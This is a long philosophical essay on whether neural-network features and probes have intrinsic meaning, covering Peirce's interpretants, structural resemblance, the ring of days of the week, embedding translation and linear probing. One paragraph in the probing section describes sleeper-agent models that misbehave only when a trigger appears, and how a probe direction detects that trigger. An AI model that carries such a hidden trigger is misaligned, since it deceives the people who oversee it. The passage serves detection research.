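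3. The sign before it therefore has no interpretant, and isn't a sign.
4. The same reasoning applies to each earlier member in turn, until nothing in the series is a sign.

For features, this would mean that a label nobody reads, such as one on an unvisited Neuronpedia page, is not a sign and does not serve as an interpretant of the activity it describes. The feature's activity would then not be a sign either.

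The capacity clause deals with this version of the problem. If a sign only has to be capable of producing an interpretant, an unread label still qualifies, because an English speaker could read it. Peirce also says in CP 2.303 that a series which comes to an end leaves the sign "imperfect, at least", which is milder than saying there was no sign. But a deeper problem remains. If each sign stands for something only because of the next one, a longer chain just postpones the explanation of how any of them stands for anything.

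In the 1860s Peirce accepted endless chains of signs, partly because he was arguing against Descartes's idea that some cognitions have no earlier cognition behind them. T. L. Short thinks that endless interpretation belongs only to this early theory, while Savan and Liszka find it in all of Peirce's accounts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peirce never explicitly gave it up, but by 1903 he had dropped the claim that an infinite chain comes before every sign, and after 1906 he thought of chains as tending towards an ideal end, a complete understanding that needs no further interpretant. CP 2.274 requires only that each interpretant be capable of producing another, not that an infinite series of interpretations actually occur, so its use of the word "endlessly" is weaker evidence against Short than it seems.

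Peirce's more practical alternative to an ideal end of inquiry was that interpretation can end in a habit. As Lalor (1997) explains in *The Classification of Peirce's Interpretants*, Peirce held that the meaning of a general concept must itself be general. A feeling or a single effort isn't general enough. A further thought may be, but it is another sign and needs its own interpretant. A habit is general and needs no further interpretant, so Peirce called it the "ultimate logical interpretant". A gardener's thoughts about a molehill can end in a habit of checking the lawn for tunnels, and a researcher's reading of a label can end in a habit of expecting the feature to be active on some sentences and not on others.

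Two philosophers of mind, Barbara von Eckardt and Gerard O'Brien, use a related idea to explain mental representation. Von Eckardt adopts Peirce's three places as a representing vehicle, a represented object and an interpretation. The interpretation is an effect on a subject that brings the subject into a suitable relation to the object. For public signs such as maps, O'Brien says, this effect is a thought about the object. This can't fully explain mental representation, because a thought is itself a mental representation and would need explaining in turn. But O'Brien argues that thoughts about an object change how we are disposed to behave towards it, and a vehicle in the brain could have the same effect directly. If we can describe these dispositions without mentioning further representations, we avoid the regress.

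O'Brien concludes from the triadic view that vehicles such as words, photographs and maps aren't about anything apart from their interpretations. On their own, they have only the capacity to trigger the right effects in us. Peirce might have described an unread map in nearly the same way, but he was willing to call it a sign because it has that capacity, whereas O'Brien uses the word "represent" only for what happens when somebody reads the map.

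O'Brien acknowledges a problem with ending the regress this way. If dispositions to behave interpret a vehicle, they may also be enough to determine what it is about, which would seem to make its connection with its object unnecessary. Daniel Dennett accepts something close to this. On his view, a system's patterns of behaviour determine the content of its states, so content is a product of cognition and can't be among the causes of behaviour. O'Brien wants to keep content as a cause, and he looks for the connection between vehicle and object in their resemblance.

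Suppose that a feature in Llama is active on every "Hates", but no later layer uses it and nobody ever trains the autoencoder that would find it. By the bullet-hole test, its activity has the character of an index, because the word causes it. On O'Brien's account, the activity is not about anything, because it does not affect anything Llama is disposed to do. Under CP 2.275, it could still be a sign, but only if something can be "fully capable" of producing an interpretant when the only thing that could interpret it has not been built.

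## Can the geometry of activations fix a meaning without a reader?

Distances and angles between a network's activations are intrinsic to it because they are relations between its own parts, just as having longer legs than arms is intrinsic to a person. If a feature's place in this geometry determined what it is about, the feature would need no reader, and its label could describe something the network has by itself.

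### Resemblance between structures

Like Peirce's icons, the idea relies on resemblance, but of a more abstract kind. O'Brien's *How Does Mind Matter?* (2015) starts from the philosopher Robert Cummins's 1989 objection that thinking of something red and round doesn't make anything in the brain red or round. Structural resemblance avoids this problem because two systems can have the same pattern of relations without sharing any other properties. By 1996 Cummins himself was defending a theory of content based on structural resemblance.

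On O'Brien's definition, a set of states resembles a set of objects if we can match at least some of the states one-to-one with objects, and relations among the states with relations among the objects, so that

$$R(a,b) \Rightarrow R^{*}(f(a), f(b))$$

Here $f(a)$ is the object matched with state $a$, and $R^{*}$ is the relation matched with $R$. On a map, $R$ might be "is to the left of" and $R^{*}$ "is west of". If the matching covers everything on both sides, the two systems are isomorphic.

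O'Brien's main example is a thermostat with a metal strip that bends as the room cools, until it closes a circuit that lights the furnace. The temperature causes the bending, but O'Brien argues that the thermostat works because the strip's curvature corresponds to the temperature. The strip would be useless if it warmed and cooled without changing shape, but would work just as well if its curvature matched the temperature only by coincidence.

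Resemblance is also an appealing basis for meaning in language models because many of them learn from text alone. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a model to an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages, including some about coconuts, which it has never experienced. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains that some researchers respond by appealing to structure, since the octopus's internal states could mirror relations among things it has never encountered.

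*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that a network's accurate predictions about new data would be a miracle if its representations did not at least roughly correspond to entities and laws in its training data, "and thus in the natural world". The inference from the data to the world is fairly safe for a network trained on physical measurements. But a language model is trained on sentences, and it could predict those by mirroring how people write.

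### Days of the week in a ring

The days of the week are the best-known example of this kind of structure. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to find features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped features with similar directions and looked at the shape each group's activations formed. In GPT-2, the days lay in a circle in calendar order, as did the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral, the days and months also formed circles.

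To test whether models use these circles, the researchers asked each model 49 questions, such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers then moved the activation for the day in the question to another day's place on the circle, and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answers almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a question about the other day. GPT-2 also had the circle, but it got only 8 questions right, compared with 7 expected from guessing. So a model can have a circle with the days in order and still be unable to do the arithmetic that the circle seems suited to.

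Engels and colleagues also found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day's activation towards the previous or next day, as if the ring represented time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. Clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.30° around the ring, where neighbouring days are between 44.33° and 59.81° apart, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day changed Llama's predicted train departure time by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). An equally large push out of the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours.

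When they moved the activation steadily around the ring at layer 2, Llama's later activity and output changed in seven steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. They conclude that the ring behaves like seven separate states. Part of the pattern came from Llama's output scores for the names of the days, and they are unsure how reliably low sensitivity identifies states that a model normally occupies. Still, their results narrow what the ring could resemble, since it mirrors the order of the seven days but apparently not the passage of time through a week.

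It is also less clear now than in 2024 whether Llama calculates with the ring. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and colleagues (2026) in which Llama solves problems about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier interventions unless the model can use both methods.

### Which point is Monday?

Suppose that the seven points were evenly spaced, 51.43° apart, and number them from 0 to 6. For each $k$ from 0 to 6, both of these renumberings leave every distance between points unchanged:

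$$p \mapsto p + k \pmod 7, \qquad p \mapsto k - p \pmod 7$$

The formula on the left rotates the ring and the one on the right reflects it. Each has seven values of $k$, so the ring maps onto itself in 14 ways, including the rotation by zero. Someone given the unlabeled ring could therefore assign the days to its points in 14 ways that fit the calendar equally well. Each point would be Monday in two of them, once with the week running clockwise and once anticlockwise.

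The ring's shape still eliminates all but 14 of the $7! = 5{,}040$ ways to assign seven days to seven points. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) measures ambiguity as the conditional entropy $H(I \mid R)$, the uncertainty that remains about an interpretation $I$ once we know the representation $R$. If all the assignments are equally likely, the ring reduces this uncertainty from $\log_2 5040 \approx 12.3$ bits to $\log_2 14 \approx 3.8$ bits. But the ring leaves the uncertainty about which point is Monday at $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits, and labeling a single point requires exactly this information. Once somebody labels any two of the points, the ring determines the other five.

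Llama's actual ring is uneven, so it probably has no exact symmetry and each point has a distinctive position. But all days are equally long, apart from clock changes, so the calendar has no wide and narrow gaps to match those in the ring. Writing about the days may well be uneven, since people do different things at weekends. We could perhaps find Monday by matching the ring to that pattern, but then the ring would resemble how people use the seven day names rather than the days themselves.

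Links to other features could also break the symmetry. If one point had close links to features for church services and the next to features for going back to work, we would guess that the points represent Sunday and Monday. But we would then have to explain how those features got their content. If they got it from their own neighbours, the explanation soon requires the structure of the whole network.

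Lässig tried the idea on a small scale, with networks that recognise handwritten digits and have one output neuron for each digit.

1. Shuffle a network's ten output neurons, and calculate how similar the incoming weights of each pair are.
2. Average the same similarities over five reference networks in which the order of the neurons is known.
3. Try all 3,628,800 orderings of the shuffled neurons and choose the one that best fits the average.

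The method identified every neuron in ten networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training. In networks with standard training, it identified 38%, compared with 10% by chance. When Lässig used only two neurons, the simplest case of the ring's problem, the method did no better than chance because the similarity between two things is the same in both directions.

The perfect score is impressive, but the names of the digits came from the reference networks. Lässig's measure for the experiments is $H(I \mid R, C)$, where the context $C$ includes those names. The 38% may be a bigger problem for a theory of intrinsic content, because both kinds of network classified digits about equally well. If the geometry of the output neurons made one of them stand for threes, we would expect the standard networks to distinguish threes less clearly, and they didn't. A defender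 of the theory would have to find the missing structure elsewhere in those networks.

### Newman's objection

Even a structure with no symmetry does not determine what it is a structure of. The mathematician Max Newman made this point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know little more about the physical world than its structure. Newman argued that any collection with enough members has whatever structure we like if we can choose the relations.

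We can match seven teaspoons, in any order, with the seven points on the ring. If we then call two spoons "adjacent" whenever their points are neighbours, the spoons mirror the ring perfectly. So if we know only that the ring mirrors some relation or other among a set of things, we can conclude only that the set has at least seven members. Williams has the same worry about theories that base content on structure alone, because they would make practically anything a representation of practically everything.

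Banning relations that somebody made up for the purpose, and allowing only ones like "comes the day after", rules out the teaspoons but not the seven musical note names. A to G also form a cycle, and their order was established long before language models existed.

O'Brien replies that a system's behaviour selects the domain it represents. Because the thermostat controls a furnace, its strip represents air temperature and not some other quantity with the same structure. On this view, resemblance then determines which temperature each curvature represents. This second step seems doubtful. If the strip's curvatures preserve the order of temperatures and the differences between them, they still do so when we add five degrees to each temperature, just as turning the ring preserves its structure. To rule out the shifted version, we need a causal fact, namely the temperature at which the strip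 actually takes each shape.

Williams instead requires the system to exploit the resemblance, so that it succeeds at some task because the resemblance is close. A rat's place cells are the standard example. Each is most active in a particular location, and cells for adjacent locations tend to be active together. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses this network to find the shortest way to a goal, so a less accurate network would produce worse routes. By this standard, Mistral's ring plausibly represents days, because moving an activation around it changes the answer, but the same case can't be made for GPT-2's ring, at least for calendar arithmetic.

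Williams adds that a resemblance to one structure can be a by-product of a resemblance to another, so a ring of activations might match the days of the week only because it matches text about them. A resemblance is also exploited only if something in the system uses it. Requiring exploitation answers Newman's objection well, but it means that geometry alone can't fix content.

### Do separately trained models share a geometry?

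In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models with different designs and training data are converging on the same geometry because they all approximate a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren (2026) describe the evidence in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Researchers give two models the same inputs and check whether pairs of inputs that are similar in one model's activations are also similar in the other's. Huh and colleagues found that this agreement rose as models became larger and more capable, even between models trained on different kinds of data.

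Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with what shuffled data would produce, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared. Models of different kinds of data still agreed on which inputs are close neighbours, but not on the distances between them. On a ring of days, agreement about neighbours is compatible with all 14 assignments, whereas agreement about unequal distances might have narrowed them down.

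Landau and Keren argue that even perfect agreement between models would not settle what they represent. If a horse in bad light activates the same state as a dog, the state could be mistaking the horse for a dog, or it could represent both dogs and horses in bad light. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The same question arises when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature activates weakly on other monuments. Two models that both respond to the horse would be perfectly aligned whichever reading is correct.

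Comparisons of this sort also rely on the experimenters knowing which activations came from the same input. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did without that knowledge in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Their system, vec2vec, translates text embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise whole passages) from one model's space into another's. It had embeddings of a million passages from each of the two models, drawn from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers, and the two sets shared no passages.

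The translator consists of small networks that map embeddings from both models into a shared space and back out. Another network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, while the translator learns to make them hard to distinguish. The translator also learns to recover the original embedding after translating it to the other model's space and back, and to preserve the relations between pairs of embeddings. To test the translator, Jha and colleagues translated the embedding of a new passage and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 embeddings in the target space belonged to the same passage.

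| Translation | Search data, before translation | Search data, after | Tweets, after | Hospital records, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| Stella to GTR | 0% | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GTE and Stella embeddings matched perfectly without any translation, so the last row is not evidence for vec2vec. The other rows are evidence for it, because those models' embeddings had nothing useful in common before translation. Results are much weaker for hospital records, which differ greatly from the training passages. Training was also unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several attempts. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), aligns embedding spaces with linear transformations.

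Vec2vec can succeed where the bare ring fails because a million embeddings form a lopsided cloud, with many passages on some topics and few on others. Presumably no rotation or reflection maps this cloud onto itself. The cloud is lopsided partly because of which texts were chosen. Both models embedded samples of the same collection, so the match depends on the data as well as the models.

Reading a translated embedding also involves the target model. To find out what a leaked email was about, Jha and colleagues move its embedding into the space of a model they can query. They then use that model to embed possible topics, written in English, and pick the topic whose embedding is nearest. If they couldn't query either model, they would have only a table of correspondences between two sets of numbers, like someone who has matched the characters of two undeciphered scripts.

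A defender of intrinsic content can reply that the target model only supplies the wording, and that the email's embedding had its content all along. That may be true, but a translation is correct in this experiment only if it lands nearest to the target model's embedding of the passage that the source model received. The right answer for one of Lässig's neurons is the digit that it learned to detect in training. In both cases, facts about causes determine the right answer, and the geometry allows somebody to recover it. So geometry can be excellent evidence of content without constituting it, just as tree rings are evidence of a tree's age.

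### Holism and the neighbours of a feature

If a feature's meaning depended on the whole pattern, some form of holism would be true. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, defends the view that language models embody a holistic picture of meaning, on which a word's meaning depends partly on its relations to other words. In a model's space, words with similar meanings lie close together. Two spaces with different numbers of dimensions can therefore capture the same meaning if a word has the same nearest neighbours in both. This agreement between neighbours is close to the kind that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction.

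Sparse autoencoders rebuild each activation by adding features together, but Grindrod argues that this doesn't make the features parts of a word's meaning. On the view Grindrod rejects, "king" would instead get its meaning from component features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, and its closeness to "queen" would just be a consequence. Grindrod compares this to printing every English word on its own sheet and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would recur, and we could rebuild different words from the same pieces, but the pieces would not be parts of the words' meanings.

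Features also look unsuited to being basic units of meaning. Grindrod examined the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*, using the features that Bricken and colleagues published, and found four noticeably active. The strongest, at 45% of its maximum, was a feature for "grow" and its inflections. The others, at between 8% and 15%, were for "-ing" endings, words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs to do with the body. The "grow" feature carries nearly all of the word's core meaning, so the features hardly break that meaning down into anything simpler. A random sample of features from Google's Gemma 2 included ones for salt, air conditioning and aviation regulations. A dictionary with tens of millions of features also has more entries than English has words, which makes it an odd candidate for a basic vocabulary.

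Grindrod concludes that features belong in the same network as words and have neighbours of their own, provided that features are "countable". The worry is that a network must have separate nodes, whereas there are infinitely many directions between any two. Grindrod answers that we don't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. The argument requires gaps between features, which countability doesn't guarantee, because fractions are countable and there is always another one between any two. Gupta and colleagues found gaps between the days of the week. After they removed the shift that the preceding words gave to all seven days alike, activations from 32,799 web excerpts fell into seven clusters. Colours, which they leave for future work, would be a harder test, because days are already discrete.

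This kind of holism is compatible with content being intrinsic to the network, since every feature in an exact duplicate of Llama would have the same neighbours in the same places. Newman's objection still applies, because a network that relates words only to other words has the same structure as many other things. Holism does create a problem for labelling features one at a time. Forty passages for one feature give an explainer no direct information about the features around it, and a list of the nearest features might not be enough either. When Lässig trained a separate network to identify the digit neurons, its accuracy fell substantially if it received only a neuron's own similarities to the other nine, without the similarities among those nine.

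## Does a probe measure the network or the reader?

The shape of the ring of days did not determine which point is Monday, but a probe could learn this from a few labelled examples. A researcher supplies the labels and chooses the probe. A probe's success could therefore be due to the network, the probe or both.

### Training and testing

To train a linear probe for truth, researchers run the network on a few thousand statements that they have already marked true or false, and save the activation $h$ at one layer for each statement. The probe multiplies $h$ by a list of weights $w$, adds an offset $b$ and converts the result into a probability:

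$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the marks as well as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Researchers then test the probe on statements outside the training set. The probe's weights $w$ define a direction in activation space, and the readout depends only on how far the activation extends along it. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are more complex probes that add one or more nonlinear layers.

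A simpler way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation for one group of prompts from the average for another. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues used this method in 2024 on "sleeper agents", models that behave badly only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as the year 2024. The direction came from pairs of prompts in which the model answers yes or no to a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?" Neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in these prompts. Yet a prompt with the trigger scored higher along this direction than one without it more than 99% of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that activations with and without the trigger lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. If so, the probe works well as a detector, but its success is weak evidence that this direction stands for danger inside the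 network.

### What an activation carries information about

On one philosophical view, readers don't matter, because a state means whatever it carries information about. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the standard definition. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

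where $k$ is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank if its reading makes this certain. The connection has to be lawful, so a thermometer carries information about the room it is in, but not about a room next door that happens to be equally warm.

The $k$ seems to make information depend partly on what the reader already knows. Learning that a knight is not on one square tells a chess player where it is only if she already knows that all but one of the other squares it could have moved to are occupied. Dretske calls this concession minor and insists that information was in the world "before we got here". On this view, a truth probe is an instrument like the gauge, and it measures something that was already in the activation.

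Probes make errors, so few activations would meet a standard of certainty. Dretske required certainty because he thought information should survive copying. If one signal makes a fact 91% likely and a second signal makes the first 91% likely, the second may leave the fact less than 90% likely. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought the requirement was a mistake, but not fatal to the general plan.

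A bigger difficulty is that a signal carries many pieces of information at once. Any signal that a shape is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. An activation that depends on the word "Hates" may carry information about a verb, a capital letter and a final "s", and researchers could train a successful probe for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a related problem with causes. Even if only dogs produced a certain brain state, images of dogs on the retina would produce it too, so it is unclear why the state should be about dogs rather than retinal images. Similarly, the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature depends on the bridge's name, the tokens that make up the name, and the activations of every earlier layer.

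Dretske answers that a belief's content is the kind of information a state came to carry during learning, so a false belief is a state that fails in its function of carrying that information. Other philosophers have proposed different ways to pick out the right cause, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none is generally accepted. Researchers can't apply Dretske's solution with a probe, because a probe is trained on how activations correlate with a researcher's labels, not on the history of the network's training.

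### Information for a limited reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the reader into the definition of information. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors that a reader may use. The uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once the reader has $X$ is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

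Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the correct answer $y$ after receiving $x$, and the formula finds the lowest average penalty that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach or approach. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the same quantity for a reader that doesn't receive $X$. The $\mathcal{V}$-information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

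If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this quantity equals Shannon's mutual information, the usual measure of how much one variable reveals about another. For smaller sets, the quantity can be far lower. An encrypted message has as much Shannon information about an enemy's plans as the plain text, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader without the key can use almost none of that information.

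A small example shows how much the reader can matter. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and let $Y = a \text{ XOR } b$, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

| $a$ | $b$ | $Y$ | $ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first three columns are the even-sum relation that pairwise facts could not distinguish from the odd-sum one. Together $a$ and $b$ determine $Y$, so they carry 1 bit of Shannon information about it. A linear reader computes a score $s = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ and predicts $Y = 1$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. To predict $Y$ correctly, the scores must be negative in the top and bottom rows and positive in the middle two. But both pairs of scores add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2c$, so no choice of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $c$ works.

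To find the best it can do, let $m$ be the score in each row, with its sign reversed where $Y = 0$, so that a positive $m$ favours the right answer. The penalty in that row is $\log_2(1 + e^{-m})$. The four values of $m$ always sum to zero, and because the penalty curve bends upwards, the average penalty is at least the penalty at $m = 0$, which is 1 bit. The reader can do no better than answer "50%" every time:

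$$I_{\mathcal{V}} = 1 - 1 = 0$$

Now give the same kind of reader the product $ab$ as a third input. Since $Y = a + b - 2ab$, the score

$$s = t(2a + 2b - 4ab - 1)$$

is $t$ when $Y = 1$ and $-t$ when $Y = 0$. The remaining uncertainty is $\log_2(1 + e^{-t})$, which is about 0.01 bits at $t = 5$ and shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. The reader can therefore get as close as it likes to the full bit.

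The product $ab$ adds no Shannon information, because $a$ and $b$ determine it. Xu and colleagues conclude that computation can create usable information. One neuron is enough here, since $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ equals $ab$. If a layer outputs this product along with $a$ and $b$, a linear probe extracts no information before the layer and nearly a full bit after it. Both results are facts about the network, even though a more powerful probe would find the full bit both before and after the layer.

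Once we specify the family of probes $\mathcal{V}$ and the texts, the network determines the $\mathcal{V}$-information, even if nobody trains a probe. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of $\mathcal{V}$ as a hypothesis about how the network stores the property.

### What an unlimited reader would find

It might seem better to avoid the choice by using the most powerful probe available. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, recommended this as the best way to estimate Shannon information, and then proved that a perfect estimate would reveal nothing about the network. Let $S$ be a sentence, $T$ a grammatical property of its words, and $\text{BERT}(S)$ the embeddings that Google's 2018 model BERT computes from the sentence. Processing can't add Shannon information, so

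$$I(T; S) \geq I(T; \text{BERT}(S))$$

If no two sentences have the same embeddings, some function can recover each sentence from its embeddings. Applying that function is also processing, so the inequality holds in the other direction too, and the two quantities are equal. The proof doesn't depend on BERT's training, so it would also hold for a network with random weights, provided that the network gave different sentences different embeddings.

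Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) explain in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". An unlimited decoder could identify objects from retinal activity, even though the retina doesn't recognise objects.

Pimentel and colleagues also trained large probes on a multilingual version of BERT in 11 languages and compared it with fastText, which gives a word the same embedding in every sentence. On parts of speech, their estimates put BERT ahead in five languages, by less than 9% of the total uncertainty, and slightly behind in the other six. On grammatical relations between words, BERT was ahead in all 11, by at most about 12%. The theory says that BERT can't fall behind if the probes are perfect, and they attribute the six part-of-speech results to limited training data. So their estimates depended on the limits of the probes they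 trained, even though they were trying to measure the information available to an unlimited reader.

They concluded that research should focus on how easily a reader can extract a property. Hewitt and colleagues accept the proof but think it shows only that probes were never meant to measure Shannon information. A code that gave every sentence its own arbitrary number would have as much Shannon information as BERT but would be less useful.

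### Random answers as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already tried to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from activations in ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave each distinct word a random tag, the same in every sentence, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe has to memorise them. Their measure, "selectivity", is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones.

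| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large MLP could have memorised much of its answer. The control also changed how the layers compared. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

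However, selectivity doesn't isolate the probe's contribution. To memorise a word's random tag, a probe must identify the word from its activation, so the control score also depends on the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. It would have ranked worst on selectivity among the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why anyone should penalise memorising, which is a large part of knowing a language.

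Random labels are still a useful check, but they are less suited to probes with little capacity to memorise, such as directions found by subtracting one average from another. For these, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses both random labels and random directions as controls, and judges results against the spread of each.

### A truth probe and the features behind it

Even a highly selective probe might detect information that the network never uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for this in Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 Google model. They gave the model factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly.

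1. They reproduced a truth probe by Bürger and colleagues (2024) at layer 20. A true statement scored higher than a false one 98% of the time.
2. With a sparse autoencoder of 16,384 features, they ranked each feature by how closely its direction $d_i$ aligned with the probe's weights, using $|w \cdot d_i|$.
3. They ranked the same features by how strongly a small change in each one's activity would shift Gemma's preference between "True" and "False".
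4. They removed sets of features from the activation by subtracting $f_i d_i$ for each, and counted how many answers flipped.

The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200, which is far more than chance but still a small minority. Removing features that were high in both rankings flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing the same number of features that were high only in the probe's ranking flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped about 1%. However, the probe-only features moved the probe's readout more, by 0.24 on a relative scale against 0.05 for the shared ones. Gemma still always answered "True" or "False", so garbled output didn't cause the flips. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for the shared features against 8.5% for the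 probe-only ones.

A further comparison, averaged over five runs, complicates the paper's title. Each set contained 16 features.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in probe readout |
|---|---|---|
| Largest actual contribution to the readout | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

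The top row accounts for both each feature's activity and its alignment with the probe. These features moved the probe most and flipped the most answers, nearly as many as removing the probe's entire direction (18.1%). So this probe does detect something that affects Gemma's answers. But as Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge, the probe's weights alone don't identify the features responsible.

Removing the shared features didn't make Gemma honest, and its accuracy on 800 statements fell from 40% to 33%. Eighty-six answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. This is partly because Gemma had originally answered "True" 710 times, but "True" answers were also more likely to flip (12% against 4%). The study covers one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task, so the percentages may not apply to others.

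Tiwari and colleagues left another probe out of their main tests because its most heavily weighted features depended on how they trained it. They trained it several times with different penalties on large weights, and its accuracy on the training data was always between 98% and 100%. But of the 30 features weighted most heavily without a penalty, about 23 remained in the top 30 under a mild penalty, 18 under a stronger one and only 4 under the strongest. The separation between true and false statements in Gemma's activations is a fact about the network, but the direction a probe uses to separate them depends partly on how somebody trained the probe.

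### The brain's own receiver

Brain imaging has the same problem, since researchers also train classifiers on scans. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) distinguish between treating the experimenter and the rest of the cortex as the receiver of a signal. They illustrate the difference with a wire from a thermostat to a heater. One heater might run for as long as current flows, while another might switch on or off at each pulse. The same current affects the two heaters differently, so measuring it doesn't reveal what it signals.

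A neuron might fire rapidly whenever an animal sees an object, but if later brain areas respond only to the timing of its spikes, its firing rate carries information for the experimenter and not for the brain. Classifiers can detect the orientation of lines from slight biases among voxels, the small blocks into which a scanner divides the brain. But a typical voxel contains around 40,000 neurons, and nothing in the brain uses voxels as units. De-Wit and colleagues don't think a correlation with behaviour is enough to show that the brain uses a signal either. They want evidence that activity in one area changes activity in an area that receives its output.

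They conclude that there is no objective information, but much of their disagreement with Dretske is over the word "information". Whether one brain area responds to another depends no more on the experimenter than whether a gauge responds to fuel. Their argument does establish that a researcher who wants to know what a state signals within a system should choose $\mathcal{V}$ to match what the system's next stage can compute. In Peirce's terms, the experimenter's classifier belongs to the labelling triad and the next brain area to the processing triad.

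### Is a linear reader the network's own?

If transformers themselves read activations linearly, then a linear probe already matches the next stage. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, defend linear probes this way. A transformer's final step multiplies the last activation by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which produces a score for every possible next token. Attention heads also use matrices to copy information between positions. Saurez and colleagues call a property $f$ communicable if some weighting $\phi$ of the outputs recovers it in every context $c$:

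$$\phi^{\top} W_U h(c) = g(f(c))$$

Here $g$ assigns a number to each value of the property. If we write $w$ for $W_U^{\top}\phi$, the left side is $w \cdot h(c)$. So if two contexts have the same value of $f$, their activations must extend equally far along $w$ and can differ only at right angles to it. The paper concludes that the network must encode the property in the same subspace in every context.

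This result is weaker than it seems, because the definition already assumes that a linear reader succeeds. The definition also allows any weighting $\phi$, including ones that no part of the network computes. A vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has entries, so almost any direction equals $W_U^{\top}\phi$ for some $\phi$. At the last layer, a property is therefore communicable more or less whenever a researcher's linear probe could recover it exactly, so the theorem doesn't distinguish the network's reading from the researcher's.

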